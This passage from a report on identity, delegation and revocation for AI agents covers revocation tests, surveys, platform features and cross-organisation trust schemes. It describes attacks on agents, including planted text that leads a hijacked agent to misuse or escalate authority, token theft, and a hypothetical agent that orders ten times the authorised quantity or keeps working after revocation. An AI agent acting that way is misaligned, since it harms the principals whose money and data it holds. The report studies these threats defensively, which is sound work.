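To test whether a system can reach C3 and still fail, the researchers ran 16 cloud machines with Keycloak, an open-source identity server that sent real CAEP events. Two receivers each passed the events to four gateways. In the faulty runs, the researchers blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every event, but its gateways did not stop any calls. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 reached those gateways, and each of the 112 created a file or a database record. The result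 was the same in 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When delivery worked, no forbidden call took effect.

The figure of 112 calls, just under half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail. The test shows that a sender looking only at acknowledgements can't tell a revocation that worked from one that did nothing. At Alice's company, an administrator's screen could show that S's gateway had received the notice while Q was still placing orders through it.

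Liu and colleagues then let an agent choose its own steps in ten file and database tasks, running each task twice per condition. When a revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something.

Their monitoring program marks a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it, the observation period has ended, and independent checks of the files and database show no forbidden change. The program covers only the gateways on its list, so an old gateway that nobody registered could still let Q through. A company without such a monitor could at least send a harmless request with the revoked token through each gateway and see whether it fails.

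### Work already under way

Even if every gateway now refuses Q, work that Q requested earlier may still go ahead. Before Alice cancelled, Q had put a message in S's queue asking S to reserve 40 laptops and confirm the order at 15:00. S's own software will handle that message, perhaps without checking Q's token again. Zhou and Zhang describe similar cases, in which a sub-agent can continue after its parent changes the plan, or a stored result can remain available after an agent has lost access to the source.

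Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are not enough:

- **A reply confirming cancellation** shows that a service accepted the request or tried to act on it. In MCP, and in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, cancellation relies on cooperation and doesn't guarantee that all the work has stopped.
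- **The end of a process** shows that one program has stopped, but its queued messages and timers may be on other machines.
- **Token revocation** stops future uses of one token. It doesn't reach other credentials derived from that token or an operation that a service has already accepted.

All three could be true of Q at 14:05, and S could still confirm the order at 15:00.

Their solution has two main steps. First, a central ledger ends the current period of Alice's grant, so that no agent can create new authority from it. Each service then installs a fence, which is a check at the last point where the service can refuse an action. S's fence would reject the 15:00 confirmation because it relies on authority from the period that has ended. Both steps are necessary because ending the grant alone doesn't stop actions that are already scheduled.

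After that, the system must account for every message between services and every action that a service accepted before its fence was in place. It then gives one of three results. "Quiescent" means nothing can take effect under the old grant any longer. "Not quiescent" means the system has found something that still can. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and a timeout never turns this result into a success.

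Q, as a shared agent, might continue the same work under the design team's authority if the team also wants laptops. Zhu and Wang permit this only after a new authorisation decision links the unchanged operation to a current grant that doesn't depend on Alice's. VERA's graph shows that Q may keep working, but doesn't by itself establish which grant a queued message relies on.

Zhu and Wang tested these rules with 17 cases on a local system. Several cases used an action that an agent had already scheduled before the shutdown:

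| What the system did | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed the cancellation only | Late action went ahead in both cases |
| Ended the grant but installed no fence | Late action went ahead in the one case |
| Ended the grant and installed a fence | Service blocked the action in both cases |
| Restarted after installing the fence | Service blocked the action in the one case |
| Used a second process with out-of-date records | Service blocked the action in the one case |

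All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker confirmed the results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation. The actions were harmless test records and involved no outside service, so the tests are better evidence that the design's logic is sound than that it is practical.

The guarantees hold only if the list of services is complete and each service installs a fence and honestly reports what it accepted. S might refuse to do this for one customer, and then the best result Alice's employer could get is "indeterminate". That result is still useful because someone would know to telephone S before 15:00.

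The Coalition for Secure AI allows grace periods for operations in progress but favours fast revocation when the risk is high. A grace period makes sense when stopping halfway would do damage, such as leaving stock removed from one warehouse record but not added to another. It would be a mistake for Alice's purchase, because Q would use the extra time to complete the order she had cancelled.

### When S has already accepted the order

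If S accepted the order before Alice cancelled, withdrawing Q's access prevents another order but doesn't cancel this one. Zhu and Wang likewise say their guarantee doesn't cover reversing earlier actions or erasing information an agent has already seen. If S gave Q a confidential price list, revoking Q's token doesn't remove the prices from Q's memory.

The company needs compensation, which in software means a new action that offsets an earlier one. It could ask S to cancel the order, or return the laptops for a refund if they have already shipped. S may refuse or charge a fee. If Alice wanted 40 laptops and Q ordered 400, the right compensation would be to cancel 360, but that number could not be determined from Q's credentials by any revocation system.

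The law may even bind the company to an order that Q places after the withdrawal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the company gave its agent, from ostensible authority, which others may reasonably believe the agent has because of how the company presented it. At common law, revoking actual authority doesn't by itself end ostensible authority. If S had filled Q's orders for months and nobody told it about the change, the company might have to pay for the next order. The paper proposes sending each revocation to software at the other party, which would then block dealings with the agent. The message would also give S notice that Q's authority had ended.

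Compensation also needs someone with the authority to carry it out. Once the company has revoked Q's access, Q can't cancel its order. The company could give an employee or another agent permission to cancel orders but not place them. Whoever uses that permission should first check with S that the order exists, and should give each cancellation a unique number, for the same reason that each order needs one.

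## What organisations do and what tests find

Many companies give some of their agents a separate identity and let others use an existing one. Most of the evidence comes from surveys paid for by companies that sell identity or security products, so who sponsored a survey and what it asked matter as much as the percentages it reports.

### How companies identify their agents

The most detailed survey appears in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. One question asked how organisations typically represent an agent's identity when it performs an action. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

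- 52% used an application or workload identity.
- 43% used a shared or generic service account.
- 36% gave the agent its own dedicated identity.
- 31% let the agent work under a human user's identity.
- 12% weren't sure.

The answers add up to 174%, which means many companies use several methods. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it does not establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity. A company with 500 agents under dedicated identities and one under Alice's account would count once towards each figure. The 52% is also hard to interpret because several agents can share a workload identity.

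The survey's best-known figure is that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's. This figure covers everyone except the 32% who said they could tell them apart "very clearly", so it includes anyone who chose a milder answer. On another question, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

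Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access typically depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said that it depends on the permissions of the person making the request. Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for an agent's mistake. Security or IT teams were the most common choice, at 28%, followed by developers at 25%. Only 6% chose the user who started the task.

The identity company Oasis Security paid for an earlier survey and helped write its questions. The survey received 383 responses in August and September 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, and more than 16% didn't track when new ones appeared. Only 14% had fully automated the process.

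These figures cover more than agents, because most respondents in *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities. According to the press release, 92% were "not confident" in their older identity systems. That figure probably includes people with moderate confidence, because the alliance's summary of the same survey instead gives the share who were highly confident.

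The newest figures come from a much larger survey, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks questioned 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Riley (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* that 53% log agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. Two in five organisations, and 46% of financial companies, could not reconstruct what an agent had done. Yet 97% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and supply chain.

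In January, 31% reported agents working under human identities. The later figure of 53% does not show that borrowing has become more common, because the Palo Alto Networks survey concentrated on software development, where programmers often run agents with their own accounts. None of the surveys appears to have drawn a random sample of companies, and even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points.

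Static credentials also remain common. Strata, another identity vendor, reports that 44% of organisations in its survey authenticated agents with static API keys and 43% with usernames and passwords. The IETF draft and the Coalition for Secure AI discourage static keys.

A company can't apply these rules to an agent it doesn't know about. In a third survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their environments. TechIntelPro reports that the survey received 418 responses in January 2026 and that Token Security, which also sells identity products, sponsored it.

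### How quickly companies can withdraw access

In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and another 35% were moderately confident. To limit access, 49% said they would disable the identity the agent uses, 49% would revoke its session tokens, and 42% would shut down the machine or container where it runs. 7% had no clear method.

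Disabling an identity is a blunt measure when agents borrow one, because it also cuts off every other agent or person who uses it.

Reported response times are far longer than the seconds or minutes envisaged in the frameworks. In the Oasis survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 24% of organisations took more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. Riley reports an average response time of 2.5 days for compromised developer credentials, API keys and pipeline secrets, and 60% of organisations needed manual work to revoke access for non-human identities. At two calls a second, an agent could make 432,000 calls in 2.5 days.

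### A test that assumes a hijacked model

The surveys measure what security staff believe about their controls, but attacking those controls is a more direct test. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything the language model writes. A system passes only if the hijacked agent can't exceed the authority it received, can't use a stolen credential outside its own workload, and leaves records that link its actions to the delegation chain. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

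They tested four threats:

- In a confused-deputy attack, planted text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately holds.
- In token theft, an attacker copies a bearer token from an agent or a tool and uses it elsewhere.
- In privilege escalation, planted text causes an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- A compromised sub-agent with overly broad authority can do damage far outside its own part of the task.

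Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple system to represent common practice. It gave the main agent one broad bearer token, passed the token unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and let the model decide whether an action was permitted. All four attacks succeeded. This result follows almost directly from the design, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the only check. It matters only if real software works similarly.

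The researchers examined three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of MCP. LangGraph was the only one they tested by running the software. They used a real workflow but replaced the language model with a script that requested tools outside its task, and the requests went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP, they analysed the specification dated 28 July 2026.

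In their default settings, all three toolkits were vulnerable to all four threats and met none of the researchers' eight requirements. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, and developers have to add the controls themselves. MCP was vulnerable to three threats and partly resisted token theft, because each MCP token is meant for only one server.

The researchers also compared nine standards and token formats with the eight requirements. They relied on their own reading of the specifications and invited others to check it.

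| Requirement | Does MCP meet it by default? | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a person's grant | Partly | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Allow authority only to shrink | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tie credentials to one workload | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
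| Replace keys and secrets automatically | Partly | SPIFFE |
| Deliver revocations promptly | Partly | None |
| Keep complete, tamper-evident records | No | None |
| Make decisions outside the model | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

Biscuit is a token format that, like macaroons, lets holders narrow a token's permissions. No standard fully meets more than three of the eight requirements, which supports the conclusion that no single standard is enough.

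Dantuluri and Sundi also conclude that the necessary parts already exist and that nobody had combined them for agents. Their comparison of nine standards supports this less well, because none of the nine fully covers revocation or audit records. Part of that gap is due to their leaving out the Shared Signals Framework, which delivers security events such as revocations. Some of the ratings are also uncertain, because MCP's ratings for key replacement, revocation and records differ in a second table in the paper.

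### What the broker blocked

Dantuluri and Sundi then built an authorisation broker, a checkpoint between agents and their tools, in about 160 lines of Python. At each delegation, the broker issues a new short-lived token that is narrower in scope than the last and tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. It checks every tool call without using the model and logs the delegation chain.

The broker blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks aimed at its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The researchers then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but with the broker it could reach only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so delay is no reason to leave the decision to the model.

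As the researchers expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity also succeeded in using the victim's stolen token. The broker's security therefore depends on sound attestation and well-protected keys.

It would probably have allowed the order for 400 laptops as well. The tested version represents an action as a tool and a resource, such as "place an order" and "supplier S", and Q had permission for that pair. Blocking the order would require an additional condition on the quantity.

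Dantuluri and Sundi discuss a separate audit of this weakness by Mellafe Zuvic, which covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, none of them checked the actual values in each tool call before running it, although all could restrict which tools an agent may use.

The broker results come from a small, unreleased demonstration that the researchers did not connect to the four frameworks or test with a live language model. Field evidence suggests that many deployments have more basic problems. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Its researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

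### Agent identities at Microsoft

Large cloud platforms already sell some of what the frameworks recommend. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, administrators create agents from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, each agent has its own identity but not its own credentials, and the blueprint obtains tokens for it.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent gets access to a service when acting for a user. The blueprint presents its credential and receives an intermediate token for that agent. The agent then exchanges this token and the user's token for access to the service. If Q and 50 other agents came from one blueprint, someone who stole the blueprint's credential might be able to obtain tokens as any of them. Microsoft warns against using stored secrets as the blueprint's credential in production and prefers credentials that its platform manages and replaces.

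The final token identifies Alice in one claim and Q in another, and a numerical code marks Q as an agent. This matches the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Microsoft lists no claim for an earlier agent, so P would be missing. Microsoft also lets an agent have its own user account. The token then identifies its subject as a user, and a service that ignored the additional codes could treat the agent as a person.

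Microsoft's audit logs have a field that marks agents, and administrators can filter sign-in logs for them. But in records of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, an agent appears as an ordinary application, or as a user if it has a user account, according to Microsoft. An investigator has to match those records with the sign-in logs to find out which came from agents.

Microsoft also divides responsibility for each agent between owners, who handle technical administration, and sponsors, who are accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle decisions.

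### Agent identities at Amazon and Auth0

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each agent a unique identity in a central directory. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a signed token that identifies both the agent and the user. Since 30 April 2026, an agent has also been able to exchange a user's token for a narrower one for a particular outside service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). The new token also contains both identities.

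The token vault stores credentials for services such as Google Drive and Slack. AWS says that only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can use it. Q could not use a credential that another agent had obtained for Alice.

AWS is inconsistent about whether this is impersonation. Its list of features includes an "impersonation flow", in which agents use credentials that someone has given them, but its glossary describes agents that authenticate as themselves instead of impersonating users. Both descriptions may be accurate for different configurations, so customers have to check which configuration their agents use.

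How reliable the user's name is also depends on the configuration. If a user logs in with a signed token, AWS checks the token before linking the user to the agent. In the introductory tutorial, however, the caller signs in with AWS's own access system and supplies a user ID. A program that supplied Alice's ID by mistake could put her name on a task she never started.

When an agent acts for a user, Auth0, an identity service for developers, keeps the user as the token's subject. It puts the agent in an "act" claim and nests the original client inside that claim. Auth0 has adopted McGuinness's draft on delegation, although the draft is not a standard.

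The two large platforms meet more of the requests about identity than those about delegation chains:

| What the frameworks ask for | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identifier for each agent | Yes | Yes |
| A credential tied to that identifier | Partly; the blueprint holds the lasting credential | A signed token that identifies the agent |
| User and agent both named | Yes, when the agent acts for a signed-in user | Yes, with a user-bound token |
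| Earlier agents named | No claim for them | The token described covers one agent and one user |
| A responsible person on record | Owners and sponsors | Not in the basic metadata that AWS lists |
| A way to withdraw access | Disable an agent, a blueprint or all agents | Delete the agent's identity |

### What happens when an administrator disables an agent

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable one agent or a blueprint while keeping its record. Separate policies can block every agent in the organisation, including those that act for users. Microsoft recommends running these policies in a mode that only reports their effects before enforcing them. This trial run is sensible, but a company that leaves it until an attack will lose time.

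Disabling agents too broadly can also damage attribution. Microsoft warns that teams may respond by rebuilding their agents under ordinary application identities, which makes the agents harder to tell apart from other software.

A disabled agent can't obtain new tokens, but it may still hold an unexpired one. The sample token that Microsoft publishes for an autonomous agent lasts about eight hours. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation can end access sooner because it checks access in near real time instead of waiting for the token to expire (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, 2026).

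For workload identities, that feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, and developers have to opt in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. At other services, such as S, Q's old token could keep working for hours after Alice's employer disabled Q.

AWS's *Create and manage workload identities* describes how customers can delete an agent's identity, but they may also have to remove the agent's other access. In an example from the AWS security blog, the agent reads company data through a separate AWS role and uses tokens to reach outside services. Deleting the agent's identity would not by itself cancel those tokens, so the customer would have to revoke them at the outside services.

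### Stolen tokens from an AI chat tool

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August, and Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and for keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

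Restricting where the tokens worked would have prevented the theft. Okta, one of the targets, reported that the attackers could not get into its Salesforce account because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Proof of possession could also have prevented the theft if Drift had kept its private keys in secure hardware. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage without stopping the intrusion, because a chat tool rarely needs to export a customer's entire history of support cases.

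Separate identities and good logs would only have made the theft traceable. A customer can use a log entry naming Drift to identify which connection to investigate, but Drift's normal requests appear under the same name. Investigators needed other details, such as network addresses, to pick out the thieves' requests.

Attestation of Drift's software would probably have done neither, because the thieves could use the bearer tokens without running that software. Asking customers to approve the connection would not have helped either, since they had already genuinely approved Drift's access.

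Short-lived access tokens would have helped only if the thieves had been unable to renew them. Revocation ended the access, but it came 12 days after the first known theft. It also didn't cancel the passwords and keys in the copied records, so each customer had to find and replace those itself.

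## Agents that deal with strangers

In the examples so far, S trusted the authorization server at Alice's company. Suppose instead that Q finds S through a web search and the two companies have never done business. Q presents a token that names Alice and both agents, with a valid signature from login.buyer.example. S can check the signature, but anyone can register a domain, run an authorization server on it and sign tokens about employees who don't exist. The signature helps S only if S has a reason to trust whoever runs the server that signed the token.

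S also can't look up Q in the employer's registry, so it can't find out who owns Q or whether the employer has suspended it. If the companies later disagree about whether the order was for 40 laptops or 400, they have no contract that settles which company's log to rely on. S could produce the order that Q signed, but it would also have to show that the signing key belonged to the employer.

Alice's employer has the same problem with S, which might take the $60,000 and ship nothing. South points out that an agent may find a service in a public catalogue moments before using it, so the user has no basis for trusting the service either. The agent could pause and ask Alice for approval on her phone. That is reasonable for one new supplier, but requests for 20 could cause the consent fatigue described earlier.

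Booth and colleagues left agents' dealings with strangers out of the first phase of NIST's project. South considers OAuth adequate when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools. Identities such as SPIFFE's depend on control of the infrastructure, and South notes that they don't naturally extend to organisations that don't share that infrastructure.

Consumers' agents are even harder to identify. If Alice uses an agent to buy herself a laptop, no employer can vouch for it, and she may give it her password for the shop. An agent that operates her browser also bypasses the access controls that companies build into their APIs. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

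### Federation between organisations

In a federation, organisations agree to accept identities that other members issue. Two companies can set this up directly, but that takes an administrator on each side, which is too much work for a single order. OpenID Federation, one of the systems South suggests for agents, lets a third party make the introduction:

1. The employer's authorization server publishes its public keys and names the authority that vouches for it, such as an industry association.
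2. The association publishes a signed statement confirming that those keys belong to a member.
3. S already trusts the association, or another body that vouches for the association, and has its public key.
4. S follows the signed statements from the employer to that trusted body, and then uses the employer's keys to check Q's token.

The employer still issues Q's identity and can withdraw it. The association can also expel the employer, after which S would reject all the employer's agents. To end Q's access quickly, the employer has to notify S, for example through the shared signals described earlier. South also mentions OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol that lets an identity provider directly order another service to end an account's session.

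Federation fits groups that already have a body to run it, such as universities or banks. A laptop supplier and an occasional customer may not share one. S also can't learn from membership how much Q may spend, so it would still need a token that contains the limit.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth doesn't require the two sides to have any earlier relationship. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how an automated program can sign its web requests so that a website recognises it from one visit to the next. It works as follows:

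1. The agent's operator publishes one or more public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The signature has to cover the name of the website or the full address of the page, which stops someone from reusing it at another site.
3. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can allow, limit, block or log requests under that address.

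Until the website completes step 3, the address is only a claim, and the website must not base any decision on it. Signatures that use a shared secret are forbidden because they would undermine non-repudiation, as described earlier for message authentication codes.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A dishonest operator can abandon its address and set up another. The method is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. S could use it to confirm that today's visitor is the one that paid on time last month, but it would help little with a visitor's first order.

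A website can't tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or a program. The method therefore can't detect Alice's shopping agent if the agent logs in with her password and doesn't sign its requests.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter is also limited to agents that visit websites made for people. It excludes APIs, interfaces between agents, and authentication of the user. Q could therefore sign its requests when it reads S's product pages, but the standard wouldn't cover its call to S's ordering system, and the signature wouldn't identify Alice.

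Meunier and Major don't define a way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the published list, but each website may keep accepting it until its saved copy of the list expires. A website must also keep its saved copy when it can't reach the list, because otherwise an outage at the operator would disable the operator's agents everywhere at once. Only a short lifetime for each signature limits the damage from a stolen key before the saved copy expires.

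The text became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Under its charter, the group was to send the main specifications for final review in April 2026. Progress may have been slow because the group disagreed about its task. According to the IETF slides *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group had no clear view of its scope after the first meeting.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let S learn more about a visitor. It defines a card on which an operator lists its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The operator writes the card itself, so a description such as "purchasing agent for office equipment" is no more reliable than the operator.

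Companies can already use the method through Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and employs Meunier. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a form for operators to apply to its directory of signed agents, which customers can allow or block as a group. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, from Agent Community, objects that this lets Cloudflare decide which agents count as legitimate. The protocol doesn't require Cloudflare, since any website can fetch the keys and check a signature. But many small websites will probably leave that work to a company like Cloudflare, so the objection has some merit in practice.

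### Payment protocols and signed mandates

A shop accepts a card from a stranger because the card network and the customer's bank back the payment and have rules for disputes. Two payment protocols are meant to extend this arrangement to agents.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. The protocol uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. Visa approves agents and lists their public keys. A merchant uses those keys to check that an approved agent sent the request and to confirm whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. The merchant relies on Visa's judgement instead of on an unfamiliar web address, and Visa can remove an agent that misbehaves.

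Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it introduced in September 2025, concentrates on what the user approved. The user signs a mandate, a tamper-evident record of an instruction. In the original design, a purchase could happen in two ways:

- If Alice is present, Q assembles a shopping cart and S confirms its contents and price. Alice then signs a mandate for that exact cart.
- If Alice is away, she signs a mandate in advance with her conditions, such as "at most 40 laptops, at most $60,000". Q can complete the purchase only within those conditions.

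In either case, S could check the order for 400 against the mandate and refuse it, regardless of what Q had read. In a dispute, both companies and the bank could examine the same signed record instead of choosing between two private logs, which is the best solution so far to the problem of whose record counts.

A mandate shows that Alice agreed to a purchase, but not that her employer allowed her to make it. This hardly matters when a consumer pays with her own card, but when Alice buys for her employer, S would also need evidence that she may spend $60,000 of her employer's money.

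Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop specifications from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google. The final standard may therefore differ from the 2025 design. McConvey (2026) reported in September that FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo, which maintains the chip card standards, were still working on identity and payment frameworks for agents.

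### FIDO's work on agent authenticators

A passkey is a key pair that a person's device creates for one website. To log in, the person unlocks the device, which signs a random challenge from the site. A fake site can't get a usable signature, because the device uses the key only on the site it was created for.

This method proves that Alice is present, but she won't be there when her agent buys something at 3 a.m. FIDO therefore set up a second group in April, on agentic authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group wants to let users authorise an agent without giving it their passwords, and to let services check that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits. It is working on extensions to existing technology, architectural frameworks and best practices, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

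The organisations involved have mostly published aims, so there is nothing to install yet. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, lists three aims in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): a durable identity that shows who deployed the agent, limits on each transaction set by the person it acts for, and a way for that person to withdraw authority at any time.

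Shikiar compares the situation to magnetic-stripe payment cards. US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014 before the industry forced a change to chip cards. The comparison is a good argument for agreeing on standards early, but it is weaker evidence that the technical problem is similar, because a chip proves that the card is genuine, while an agent standard also has to establish what the cardholder asked for. In the April announcement, Jeff Malnick of 1Password, a FIDO board member, similarly argues that the difficulty is tying a person's intent to an agent's action in a way that holds between organisations, rather than inventing new cryptography.

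### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralised identifier lets S check that Q controls a particular key without asking Q's employer. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about whoever holds that identifier. In the laptop case, the two would work together like this:

1. Q, or whoever controls it, creates a key pair and an identifier based on the public key.
2. The employer signs a credential stating that this identifier may order office equipment for the company, up to $60,000, until Friday.
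3. Q keeps the credential in a digital wallet.
4. Q sends the credential to S and signs a fresh challenge to show that it controls the identifier.
5. S looks up the public keys of Q and the employer, checks both signatures, and checks that the credential is still valid.

According to Ramil and colleagues, S often looks up keys on a blockchain because no single company controls it. SpruceID would store only public material there, such as keys and lists of issuers, and keep sensitive data elsewhere.

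The employer can revoke the credential through a status list, which is a long list of bits with one position for each credential. To revoke a credential, the employer changes its bit from 0 to 1. A list for a million credentials takes up only 125 kilobytes before compression, so S can download all of it, and the employer can't tell which credential S is checking. But S may accept a revoked credential until it downloads a new list, just as it may when it relies on a saved reply to a token check.

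S still can't tell from this whether the employer is a real company. Anyone can create an identifier and sign credentials with it, just as anyone can set up an authorization server. Even if identifiers are decentralised, strangers need an authority that both of them accept. S needs another credential, from an issuer it already trusts, that connects the employer's identifier to a registered business. For this purpose, SpruceID proposes trust registries, which are published lists of recognised issuers.

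Governments could fill that role in Europe. EU member states are due to offer the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for storing official credentials, by the end of 2026. In *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, McConvey (2026) reported that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, regard these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. A government-backed credential could confirm who Alice is, but she would still have to delegate authority to her agent separately.

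| Approach | Status | Who issues the identity | What S can verify | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | Established for people, emerging for agents | The employer | The employer vouches for Q, and a body S trusts vouches for the employer | The employer, or the body that vouches for it |
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working-group draft | The agent's operator | A key published at a certain web address signed the request | The operator, by removing the key |
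| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Company protocol | The operator creates the key; Visa approves the agent | An agent that Visa approved signed the request | Visa |
| AP2 | Under development at FIDO | The user signs a mandate | The user approved this cart or these conditions | The user's bank can refuse the payment |
| FIDO agent authentication | Early development | Not settled | Planned: the agent acts for an authenticated user, within limits | Planned: the user |
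| Decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials | Web standards, but mostly proposals for agents | The agent's controller creates the identifier; an issuer signs the credentials | Q controls the key, and the issuer signed the statement | The issuer |

### Extending existing standards or starting from portable identity

NIST wants to build on the standards companies already use. Its best argument is that OAuth and related standards have had years of testing, administrators know how to run them, and one authorization server can revoke an agent's access across a whole company. Shikiar adds that OAuth has already shown that limited, revocable delegation can work across the internet. Designers of a new system would have to solve the same problems again while companies deploy thousands of agents.

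Supporters of portable identity reply that those successes depend on somebody setting up trust in advance. SpruceID says that having a person approve a separate OAuth connection for each interaction creates too much friction. It also argues that OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully provide authority that an agent can carry between organisations, or that a service can check offline. A credential in Q's wallet would work at the twenty-first supplier as well as at the first, provided each supplier recognised its issuer.

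The main weakness of portable credentials is that they are hard to revoke. South calls revocation largely unsolved for credentials that agents can pass on without contacting the issuer, because there is no clear mechanism for notifying everyone down the chain. One remedy South suggests is to limit how many times an agent may use a credential. Like a spending limit, this works across several suppliers only if they share a count.

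Status lists and short lifetimes reduce this problem, and OAuth tokens have a similar weakness when a service checks them without contacting the server. These points are a fair defense of the approach for a single agent, but a weaker one for a chain, where S would have to check the status of every link.

For dealings between strangers, Ramil and colleagues also suggest tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance. S could then recover a loss without first finding the employer and suing it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the order for 400 was the fault of Q or of S's own web page.

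The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. SpruceID presents credentials as a complement to OAuth, and asked NIST to demonstrate the two side by side across several organisations. Ramil and colleagues would keep people's existing logins and link them to the new agent identities. They also describe SPIFFE as complementary to their framework. AP2 combined the existing card system with signed credentials from the start.

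For agents inside one company, extending existing standards is the better choice because everyone there already accepts the company's authority. Between strangers, the format of a credential matters less than who vouches for it. Payment networks have an advantage here because sellers already trust them to move money and settle disputes. They are less useful when an agent requests something other than a purchase, such as a patient's records from a hospital. A portable credential from a recognised issuer fits that case better.

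South warns that if every vendor develops its own system, an agent will need dozens of identities to operate, which would be worse than either side winning.

### Linking a person's activity

Persistent identifiers make attribution easier, but they also help companies track people. Suppose Alice's personal agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bookshop and a recruitment site. Each company sees only part of her life, but if all three sell their logs to a data broker, the broker can match the identifier and learn that one person buys a certain medicine, reads about divorce and is looking for a new job. The bookshop also has her delivery address, which the broker can use to add her name.

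How much an identifier reveals depends on how many people share it. If a company runs shopping agents for ten million customers under one Web Bot Auth address, the address reveals little about any one customer. But an address that someone uses only for their own agent identifies them almost as well as their name does. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a role or company instead of a person, and advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary.

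Companies also have information they want to keep private. If suppliers could recognise Q everywhere, they could compare their records and find out that Alice's employer had asked all of them for prices.

### Pairwise identifiers and selective disclosure

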